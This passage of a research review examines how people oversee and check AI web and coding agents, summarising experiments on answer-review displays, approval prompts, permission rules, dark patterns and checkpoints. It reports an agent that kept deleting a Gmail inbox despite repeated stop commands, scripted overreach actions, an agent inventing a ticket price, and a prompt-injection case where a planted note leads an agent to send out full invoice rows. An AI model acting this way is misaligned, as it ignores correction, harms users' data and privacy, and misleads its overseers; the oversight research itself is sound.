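Agents may settle such questions according to how a website works. Magentic-UI consistently treated users as Washington residents at the Seattle Children's Museum, whose website shows all prices on one page. At the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently treated them as non-residents, although nothing about the users differed. Benchmarks can have the same bias. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a question about shipping costs whose official answer assumes a non-residential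 address, apparently because a residential one would require ticking a box.

Changing standards also make it harder to tell why a user accepts a flawed result. A participant who calls an incomplete list good enough may never have needed the whole list, or may have lowered their standard because getting the rest would take another slow run. The user has lost something only in the second case. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by asking participants what a correct result must contain, both before the run and when they accept a result. They would also need to record separately whether participants noticed a fault and whether they accepted it.

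Most of the errors in this study were plain mistakes, not mismatches with the user's preferences. One participant believed the cart held three items when it held two, and the agent invented a ticket price. But even a better model could carry out the original request perfectly and still deliver something the user no longer wants.

### Later evaluations by Microsoft

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested redesigned displays for reviewing finished answers. In May 2026 Microsoft replaced Magentic-UI with MagenticLite, which runs on smaller models and also works with files on the user's computer. The project's documentation, Microsoft's *MagenticLite*, now lists Magentic-UI as a previous release. The announcement, Microsoft Research's *MagenticLite, MagenticBrain, Fara1.5*, mentions recent user studies as a basis for the new chat and browser views but gives no results from them. *Fara-1.5*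 (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the new browser model, says users in internal studies had "smoother interactions and better control" but gives no figures, and neither publication includes a new count of the errors that people catch.

The new model does follow more detailed rules about when to consult the user. Its predecessor always stopped before an irreversible step, while the new one can carry out the step once it has permission. Awadallah and colleagues trained it to check whether the user has authorised the step, fully specified the task and supplied any personal information the task requires. It should ask for anything missing. Under these rules, an agent working on the aquarium question should ask whether the family lives in Washington.

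The automated tests could not show how well people would answer such questions, because no user was present. The test software sent the same reply every time, an instruction to continue without making anything up or taking an unauthorised step.

The test results suggest that users who check only an agent's steps may accept many wrong results. On WebTailBench, another set of web tasks, automated judges found that the mid-sized version of the model took the right intermediate steps in 64.5% of tasks but reached the correct final result in only 32.3%.

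## Experiments on checking an agent's finished answer

People who leave an agent to work alone return to an answer and a long trace, and must decide whether to believe the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues followed their first study of Magentic-UI with two experiments on this decision. They redesigned the display of a finished run to help people catch more of the errors that the first twelve users had missed. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) tested a display built from live web pages. The new displays seem to have helped people work faster and feel surer of their verdicts, but neither team could show that people caught more errors.

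### Three summaries of a finished run

For the experiment on summaries, twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, imagined that they had given Magentic-UI a question and returned after the agent had finished. They saw the question, the agent's answer, a summary of the run and screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted, and they could also open the full trace. The questions came from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions with known answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred questions that participants could not settle from a single screenshot.

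The team compared three kinds of summary. The Flowchart summary showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows, with a frame around repeated actions, such as finding the reviews for each of six hikes. The Citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshots.

Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, instead of showing events in order. For a question about a Friday train fare, for example, one requirement was that the agent had searched for Friday trains. A tick marked each requirement the agent had met. The assumptions were listed below the requirements. These were choices the agent had made without asking, such as pricing a museum membership without guest passes.

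Each participant judged three answers with each summary, two wrong and one right.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Right answers accepted | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time on a wrong answer | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Average time on a right answer | 320 s | 574 s | 492 s |
| Average rank for preference (1 is best of 4) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
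| Average rank for help with checking | 3.25 | 2.50 | 2.25 |

The catches include replies of "insufficient information" wherever the researchers had decided that this was a correct reply.

Specification's large lead over Flowchart may come from the questions, because each summary had its own, and only two of them had wrong answers. The lead is six verdicts, and about twelve people judged each answer, so one error that was easier to spot could account for all of it. The times also suggest that the questions mattered a great deal. With Citation, people spent almost twice as long on the right answer as on a wrong one, while with Flowchart they spent longer on the wrong ones. These times include thinking aloud and typing a reason.

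The rankings had a fourth entry, the original Magentic-UI trace, which came last for preference (average rank 3.00) but first for help with checking (2.00) because of its detail. Only eight people ranked the displays for help with checking. Every display came first for some people and last for others, except that nobody put Flowchart first for checking.

### The list of requirements inside the trace

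Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a display that combined the full trace with the Specification list. A green check mark meant that the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant that it had not found enough information, and a red cross meant that it had found something that contradicted the requirement. Clicking an item took the user to the step and screenshot that the mark was based on, and each screenshot linked to the website. The comparison display was the ordinary Magentic-UI trace with a magnifying glass added.

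Twelve new participants judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. The agent now ran on GPT-5, a stronger model than the GPT-4o used for the summaries. This time the researchers rotated the displays and questions across participants and let them use the browser as they liked.

Accuracy barely changed. The table sets it beside the times and the confidence ratings, which ran from 1 to 7.

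| | Ordinary trace | Combined display | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time, wrong answer caught | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time, wrong answer accepted | 252 s | 234 s | −0.20 | −1.12 to 0.67 |
| Time, right answer accepted | 208 s | 211 s | 0.03 | −0.56 to 0.63 |
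| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence, wrong answer caught | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence, wrong answer accepted | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
| Confidence, right answer accepted | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

Every interval includes zero except the one for confidence in wrong answers that people accepted. The paper reports that people found errors faster with the combined display. They took 41 seconds less on average, but the data are also compatible with no time saved.

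The rise in misplaced confidence has slightly better support, though its interval only just excludes zero. The estimate comes from about 22 verdicts by at most twelve people. Even if the display had no effect on anything, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one of nine independent intervals would exclude zero.

With the ordinary trace, people were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one (averages of 3.64 and 5.05). With the combined display, the two averages were nearly equal (4.82 and 4.71). If the rise in confidence for wrong answers is real, people's confidence no longer helped to show which of the answers they accepted were wrong.

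### Why a reasonable process misleads people

In the experiment on summaries, six of the twelve participants explained at least one wrong acceptance by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One of them wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People can judge a series of steps with common sense, but they have to open the pages to judge how well the agent carried them out.

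Flowchart may have made this mistake more likely by reducing each action to a label. An agent that reads the wrong row of a price table gets the same label as one that reads the right row. One participant said Flowchart would expose an error only if a step contained a mistaken overall assumption.

Evidence could mislead people in a similar way. Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because the display showed some support for each point. Several participants believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information.

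Requirements that the agent had wrongly judged to be met also got a green check mark, and users could easily mistake the marks for the result of a separate inspection. A user short of time might reasonably look at the yellow and red items first, but would then miss the errors that the agent had not detected. One participant said the agent seemed "100% confident" in every check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the marks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they did not test the display without them.

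Hiding the agent's steps altogether would remove information that people use. Participants compared the agent's route with the one they would have taken, and checked more closely where the two differed. One found an error this way, because the agent never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, as the question required. The same participant pointed out that an early mistake makes everything after it unreliable. This is hard to see when a summary such as Citation presents the steps out of order. People also wanted to know where information came from, and several distrusted facts that the agent had taken from an AI-generated summary on a search page.

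Participants felt the lack of this context with Specification and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times for Flowchart and twice for Citation. The extra reading may partly explain why Specification took the longest and had the highest hit rate, but it is impossible to be sure because the questions differed. A record of the process seems most useful for finding a missing step or a poor source, and least useful for finding a step that the agent carried out incorrectly.

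Errors of omission are even harder to catch, because a list of actions contains only what the agent did. Every participant who used the combined display felt on at least one question that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the search was complete. The list of assumptions helped a little. In a question about dogs, for instance, it showed that the agent had picked the most common breed but could have chosen others. Two participants became suspicious when the list was short or empty, thinking it had probably left something out.

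Another study gives some support for drawing attention to assumptions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several prompts meant to make people think critically about an AI system's plan and the draft written from it. People shown a prompt called Assumptions missed errors least often, and people shown one called WhatIf missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small, and no other two groups differed significantly.

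Knowing that a run has failed may also change how people read it. In *ReUseIt* (2025), participants saw only runs in which a web agent had failed, and their task was to help it recover. All the participants found problems by watching screen recordings, but they already knew that something had gone wrong, so they had no reason to ask whether the process was reasonable. Without successful runs, the study could not measure false alarms.

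### HANSEL's live pages

Zhang and colleagues argue that most displays make people check an agent's work by reading, and that people would do better if they could work with the evidence directly. Their example is a request for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. The agent applied the student filter and sorted by price, but searched in Highland Park, a different city nearby. HANSEL opens the apartment site as the agent left it, with the location highlighted, so the user can change it to Detroit without redoing the rest of the search.

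To find out how much of a trace people need, two of the researchers read 96 agent runs and marked the steps that showed where the answer came from. An average run had about 12 steps and visited 5.2 pages, but only 3.1 steps and 2.2 pages mattered for checking the answer. The other steps were mostly failed attempts, loading and scrolling, and abandoned searches.

HANSEL makes this selection automatically:

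1. It converts the agent's log into a list of steps, each with what the agent saw, its reasoning, its action and the web address. Consecutive steps at the same address form one page.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, receives the question, the answer and the list. It picks the pages that led to the answer, along with the exact text or settings that mattered on each.
3. HANSEL opens these pages in a built-in browser and repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices to recreate what the agent saw.
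4. It highlights the chosen text and settings in red. The user can view all the pages in a grid or go through them in order.

HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that the researchers had marked as relevant, missing about one in seven. Of the pages it chose, 80.2% were relevant. Of the passages it highlighted, 83.8% were valid. Some of the invalid passages did not appear on the page, because the model had confused reasoning with page content.

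HANSEL also cannot show a page that the agent should have visited but didn't, because it looks for the pages that the agent's answer came from, whether or not that answer is right. In extreme cases it has no page to show, which is itself a warning. This would happen in one of the 96 runs, where the agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory.

Fourteen people from a university tested HANSEL, and eight of them had never used a web-browsing agent. The eight tasks formed four pairs. One pair was two price calculations, for example, and another was two searches that needed sorting or filtering. Each person did one task from each pair with HANSEL and the other with a display of the agent's answer and source links. Both displays also listed every step the agent took. One task closely resembled the aquarium question, but was about the Seattle Children's Museum and included the detail that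 the family lived in Washington State.

Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had five minutes per task to submit the correct answer, either by accepting the agent's or by finding their own. They could also use an ordinary browser.

On tasks they got right, people took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with source links. After adjusting for differences between tasks and people, the saving was 43 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 63 seconds. The saving was almost the same when tasks that people got wrong were included. The evidence for this saving is much firmer than for the 41-second saving in the test of the combined display. People also rated their effort lower with HANSEL, at 2.9 out of 7, compared with 4.4 with source links.

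Screen recordings showed that people given source links spent time moving back and forth between the agent's answer and their browser. In 10 of the 42 tasks they got right, they immediately opened the browser to redo the task. People using HANSEL never started that way in the tasks they got right, and they completed half of those tasks without leaving HANSEL.

The accuracy results are less clear. Participants submitted the correct answer in 46 of 56 tasks with HANSEL (82.1%) and 42 of 56 with source links (75.0%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), and the estimate is compatible with anything from HANSEL halving the odds of a correct answer to raising them more than sevenfold.

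When the agent was wrong, participants corrected the answer in 19 of 28 tasks with HANSEL (67.9%) and 17 of 28 with source links (60.7%). These rates count only corrected answers, so someone who rejected the Highland Park apartment but then chose the wrong one in Detroit counted as a failure. Since HANSEL makes corrections easier, its lead of two answers could come entirely from helping participants fix errors rather than notice them.

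Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, a larger and more certain increase than with the combined display. Some of the increase may be justified, because people did slightly better and had seen the evidence for themselves. Zhang and colleagues report confidence only for all answers together, so it is unclear whether people also became more confident in their wrong judgments. Even with a live page, some people apparently still trusted a reasonable process. The researchers noticed that these participants mainly checked whether the agent had taken the expected actions and did not look closely at whether it had carried them out correctly.

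### Passages, explanations and research tools

Larger experiments with AI research tools help separate the effect of showing evidence from the effect of arguing for an answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

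People's accuracy and the share of answers they accepted are enough to estimate how many wrong answers they caught. If we subtract the share accepted, Y, from accuracy, A, the right answers that people accepted cancel out and only their verdicts on wrong answers remain. With 30% of answers wrong, the hit rate is

$$H = 0.5 + \frac{A - Y}{0.6}.$$

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
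|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct verdict | 46 s | 33 s | 25 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Estimated hit rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Estimated false-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with the AI explanation were the fastest and missed more than half of the errors. Most of this doesn't show up in their accuracy, because they also rejected very few right answers, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.08). The estimated rates give similar values of sensitivity (d′), from about 1.8 to 2.0, but response bias (c) rises from 0.35 with the full article to 1.16 with the explanation. The explanation seems to have made people much more willing to accept an answer without much changing how well they could tell right from wrong. The three paragraphs made people slightly less willing to accept an answer than the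 full article did.

Irons and colleagues prompted the language model to justify every answer, although for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as an independent check, much like the green check marks in the combined display. A more balanced explanation might do less harm. Explanations hurt accuracy mainly for lists and summaries, which resemble an agent's final report more than a single place name does.

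*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar contrast when people made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions. Written reasoning made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while highlighting within the text had no notable effect.

Making people more sceptical may not be enough either. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers and engineers at NASA to edit AI-written drafts about Mars missions. Participants could question an AI system about the source papers. One display showed the system's answers with ordinary source citations. The other split each answer into separate claims, matched them to claims in the papers, and marked in red any relevant claims the answer had left out.

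People trusted the AI system less after using the detailed display, but they kept about as much of the draft and were no less confident in the result. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to limited time and the mental effort of the task. They measured reliance by the share of words people left unchanged, which is a poor guide to error catching because correcting a false number changes only one word, and someone who rewrites a whole paragraph for style may still leave the false number in.

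One experiment found a clear gain from a better display. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked worked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who could step through a diagram of the reasoning, with matching colours for each quantity, judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who read the same reasoning as plain text.

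Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called everything wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. But students also had to say which step was wrong, and their score on that task rose from 66.1% to 85.2%. Greater suspicion would not help someone pick the right step, so the diagram probably helped them find errors. These students had an easier search than an agent's user because everything they needed was on the screen and they could check each step with simple arithmetic.

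### What changed with the displays

Speed improved more consistently than any other measure. People worked faster with HANSEL, with selected paragraphs and with AI explanations. The combined display and the mathematics diagram may also have made people faster, but the evidence is less certain. However, the fastest group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues also caught the fewest errors.

Confidence rose in both tests of agent displays that measured it, without a demonstrated gain in accuracy. It did not rise among people who saw AI explanations of extracted details. They were about as sure of their verdicts as people who had the full article, though their confidence was much less justified.

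Taken together, the combined display and HANSEL made little difference to how people handled wrong answers. People caught or corrected 32 of 52 wrong answers with the new displays and 30 of 52 with the old ones. Mistakes on right answers fell further, from 5 of 52 to 1. The new displays may therefore have helped people confirm right answers more than catch wrong ones, but this is only a hint, because chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one in mistakes on right answers about one time in five.

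The hit rates may have stayed so close partly because participants could use a browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw many participants do the task themselves, which works equally well whether the display is good or bad. Several of them said they would not go to that trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

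## Experiments on stopping an agent during a task

Reviewing an agent's finished answer is too late if the agent has already sent the email or emptied the folder. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents, and distinguishes errors that nobody notices in time, errors that somebody notices but has no chance to stop, and failed attempts to stop the agent. In one of its examples of a failed attempt, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw began deleting a Gmail inbox in bulk and continued despite repeated commands to stop.

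Experiments mostly test whether people notice and refuse a bad action. The agent is usually a simulation or a recording, so a refusal always works.

### Fewer bad actions or better catching

In their live-web experiment with 48 participants, Chen and colleagues distinguished the four oversight strategies by how the user and the agent divide the work and how closely the user is involved. They measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often users successfully intervened once such an action was visible.

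The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often the agent took problematic actions than on users' ability to correct them. The agent took fewer problematic actions with plan-based strategies, but users did not become correspondingly better at stopping the rest.

Planning can prevent an error before anyone has to catch it. For example, the family going to the aquarium might write into the plan that they live in Washington. Planning protects less against errors in the details. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agent research, someone who approves a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error". An argument is a value the agent passes to a tool, such as the address an email goes to.

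If E is the number of bad actions the agent attempts in 100 runs, and S is the share of them that the user stops, the number that take effect is

$$\text{harmful actions} = E \times (1 - S).$$

A strategy can reduce harm by lowering E, the user's exposure to bad actions, or by raising S, the rate of correction. It is hard to compare strategies on E and S separately, because researchers can only measure S in runs where a bad action appears, and a strategy that prevents some bad actions also changes which ones remain.

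Suppose that users always stop 80% of obvious bad actions and 20% of subtle ones, and that reviewing a plan mostly prevents the obvious ones. In this invented example, users are equally good at catching errors under both strategies.

| Out of 100 runs | Without a plan | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious bad actions stopped | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 |
| Subtle bad actions stopped | 4 of 20 | 3 of 15 |
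| All bad actions stopped | 20 of 40 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Bad actions that take effect | 20 | 13 |

The plan lowers the correction rate from 50% to 35% and still cuts the harm by about a third. If the plan had mainly prevented subtle errors, it would have raised the correction rate, again without any change in the users. Selection can also affect which participants the rate measures. Those who plan carefully may never face a bad action, in which case the rate comes mostly from the less careful ones.

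The 48 people give a less precise estimate of the correction rate than of the exposure rate, because every run counts toward exposure but only runs with a bad action count toward correction. This may partly explain the weaker result for correction in the study by Chen and colleagues. That result does not show that all four strategies are equally good for catching errors.

Their interviews suggest one reason why correction is difficult. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether a risky moment seemed to need their judgement. Someone who thinks the agent is filling in a routine form has little reason to pause it.

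### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

Some websites use design tricks called dark patterns to make moments when a user should step in look routine. A common one is an already ticked box for sharing the user's data. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 mock shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Their 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and oversaw Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell them the study was about manipulation.

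Participants watched recordings of Operator. They could pause the video, let it play to approve the agent's actions, or skip the task to show that they disagreed. Using recordings kept the agent's behaviour the same for everyone, but it also meant that participants could only stop the agent, not redirect it.

People avoided more of the manipulations when they oversaw the agent than when they worked alone. The table shows six of the 16 dark patterns and the simple average of all 16.

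| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Extra item slipped into the cart | 70.0% | 100.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Relevant information disguised | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
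| Average of all 16 | 72.0% | 84.5% |

Tang and colleagues write that participants did better with the agent on 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures participants did better on ten, equally well on four and worse on two. Only 10 to 12 people did each task in each condition, so the apparent harm from oversight on the registration task reflects a difference of about one person.

The agent probably accounts for much of the improvement. When the researchers tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11 tasks, participants avoided an average of 98% of manipulations with the agent and 90% alone. On the five where Operator had asked for help, they avoided 54% with the agent and 33% alone. If Operator behaved in the recordings as it had in the earlier tests, people still fell for nearly half of the manipulations that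 it left to them.

The scoring also favoured caution. Participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions, and this could count as avoiding the manipulation even if they had not identified it. Every website contained a dark pattern, so the study could not measure how often people would stop an agent when there was no manipulation. Oversight may have made people better at recognising manipulation, or just quicker to end the task.

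People said they had noticed no manipulation in 66% of tasks when overseeing the agent, compared with 59% when working alone, which suggests that recognition did not improve. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose and missed tricks elsewhere on the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling.

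The display also made oversight harder. It showed the agent's text beside the browser, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, because the display showed only what it was doing. But explanations alone might not have protected them. When the researchers tested other agents without participants, two agents noted that a data-sharing box was already ticked and left it ticked.

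### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

Researchers can compare how well people stop bad actions by giving everyone the same ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, or actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

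Yan preregistered the study, which means publishing the planned outcomes and analyses before collecting the data. Participants used one of three permission systems:

- With *per-action approval*, they allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- With *automated review*, a language model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven overreach actions.
- With *standing rules*, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

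| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Necessary actions blocked | 5.9% | 3.1% | at least 2.9% |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The 2.9% figure includes only the 11 necessary actions that "never" rules blocked automatically, so any that users refused at a prompt would raise it. The time for standing rules includes the time spent setting them up.

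Standing rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3 to 26). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

The rules were weak largely because people put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions that the assistant asked them about. Another 15 overreach actions ran automatically under "allow" rules. Even for private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

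People approved 67% of overreach prompts under standing rules and 40% under per-action approval, but selection could mislead here too, because the standing-rules figure leaves out actions that stricter participants had already blocked. Counting every overreach action, whether or not it led to a prompt, removes this problem. By that measure, 60% went ahead under standing rules and 40% under per-action approval. Yan later recruited some participants only for the standing-rules group, which weakens the random assignment, but the result was similar among those recruited before this change.

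It is unclear why people approved more at the prompts after setting rules. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risks. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so this feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

Not every approval was a mistake, since people can welcome something they did not ask for. Between 84% and 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was unlikely to harm them. Far fewer approved a public post about their travels, from 21% with per-action approval to 48% with standing rules. The rate at which people blocked overreach therefore measures whether they kept to the original request, which only partly overlaps with catching errors.

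Some approvals contradicted the answers participants had given before the task to questions about similar actions. Under standing rules, the assistant asked for permission in 56 cases where the person had answered "never" to the matching question, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered, or found it easier to refuse in the abstract than during the task. The task involved no real money or messages.

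The automated reviewer had picked out all seven overreach actions. If the system had blocked every action the reviewer was unsure about, instead of asking participants, it would have stopped all the overreach and three of the 11 necessary actions. In this scripted day, participants approved most of the necessary actions that the reviewer had questioned, but they also approved 46% of the overreach, even though they knew that the assistant would ask when it was unsure.

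### How often an agent should ask for confirmation

An agent can also ask whether its work so far is correct, rather than whether it may take the next step. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people deal with agents' errors. The participants usually checked whether the result was right, looked back for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

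The researchers turned this sequence into a model that chooses when to ask. Suppose n steps have passed since the last check and each goes right with probability p. If every step takes the same time, the expected cost of checking and repairing those steps is

$$C + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{\,m-1}(1-p)\,\bigl[mD + F + (n-m+1)R\bigr].$$

C is the time to confirm the result, D the time to inspect one step, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time for the agent to redo one step. The term before the brackets is the probability that step m is the first to go wrong. The full model adds the expected time for the rest of the task and works backward from the end to find the fastest set of checkpoints.

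In the study's shopping task, the agent took 20 seconds for each of eight steps. If it made its first error at step 2 and the user checked only at the end, the agent had to redo seven steps, which took 140 seconds. With a check after step 4, it had to redo only three, which took 60 seconds. If the error came at the last step, the check after step 4 would only have added time.

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With the model's checkpoints, people finished in an average of 229 seconds, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. The checkpoints shortened the task by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the checkpoints.

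The experiment measured time and preference, so it does not establish that people noticed more errors. Six of each person's seven trials also contained an error, which gave participants good reason to expect one. Most participants (81%) agreed that the checkpoints reduced errors, but that was their impression. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly found, with finished answers, that a design can make checking faster and more comfortable without a demonstrated gain in accuracy.

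The model is based on the assumption that people recognise a wrong result whenever they check one. In the earlier observations, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those five, all in the cooking game, they saw that something was wrong but could not find the first mistake, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

Checkpoints could make a missed error especially troublesome, because once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct and the search for a later problem starts from there. Someone who approves an early mistake may then spend time searching the wrong part of the run, so frequent checks save the most time when people are good at spotting errors.

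### Whether more prompts catch more errors

More approval prompts help if the agent would otherwise take a bad action without asking. In Yan's experiment, all 15 overreach actions covered by an "allow" rule went ahead because nobody had a chance to refuse them. But a prompt about a harmless step doesn't help users catch an error in another step, and may distract them from it.

Yan's comparison of per-action approval with automated review comes closest to testing the effect of additional prompts. Both groups saw the same descriptions of the same seven overreach actions, and the per-action group also saw eight extra prompts, all for necessary work. It blocked 60% of the overreach actions, compared with 54% under automated review. Yan's intervals for the other two comparisons extend about 12 points in each direction, so a six-point difference could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts are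 also too few to show what happens after weeks of use.

The content of a prompt seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each reviewed 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. The researchers varied what the prompts contained.

In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A malicious note in a document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and then ask permission to send it to the auditor. An action guard like Magentic-UI's would not help much if its prompt showed only the recipient and the file name, because the recipient is approved and the file name looks normal.

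The simplest prompt in the experiment gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them in a statement of what the action would do, such as sending a file made from the full invoice rows. The d′ and c values here come from each group's pooled verdicts.

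| Prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Instructions and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
| Consent Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

People refused more unsafe requests as the prompts gave them more information. They also refused more safe requests, so part of the gain came from being more willing to refuse overall. The rise in d′ suggests that they also became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, but each group had only 20 people and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis.

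Most of the improvement came from adding information. Reorganising that information in the Consent Ledger lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 more percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven of 30 requests whether they used the Ledger or the log.

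The Consent Ledger's better prompts took longer to read. The median decision took about twice as long as with the short description, and people rated the work as considerably more demanding. That may be acceptable for a dozen requests in a 20-minute study, but an agent that asks about every file would use up much of the time it was supposed to save.

Users can respond to frequent approval prompts by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched to a mode that allows every action without asking. Approving actions individually often meant answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Incident reports leave out the sessions in which automatic approval did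 no harm, so they cannot show how risky it is.

In 31 reports, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, it might show only the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. A user could approve it every time without knowing what it would do.

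## An experiment with planted defects in a coding agent's work

People can read a coding agent's work and run it on their own examples, as well as approve or refuse it. Dissanayake and colleagues studied how 36 people did this. An agent wrote short Python programs for them, some with a silent defect, a planted error that the automatic checks do not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed one, they were usually confident that the code was right.

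### From interviews to six programming tasks

The team first interviewed 12 people for half an hour each about how they used AI assistants for writing, coding and other work. The interviewees said they had accepted plausible results without checking them properly, and had realised this only in retrospect. Whether they looked further depended mainly on whether the result seemed to work. They said a failure could "snap" them back into checking.

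The experiment followed from these accounts. The researchers needed defects that nothing on the screen revealed, to test whether people would check the agent's work without being prompted. They also needed visible failures followed by more tasks, to test whether people become more careful after a failure.

The 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old. Six rated themselves as beginners in Python, 23 as intermediate and seven as advanced. Their screen had a task description, a code editor, a chat panel for the agent, and an area for running the code on any input. When they asked for a change, the agent edited the file directly.

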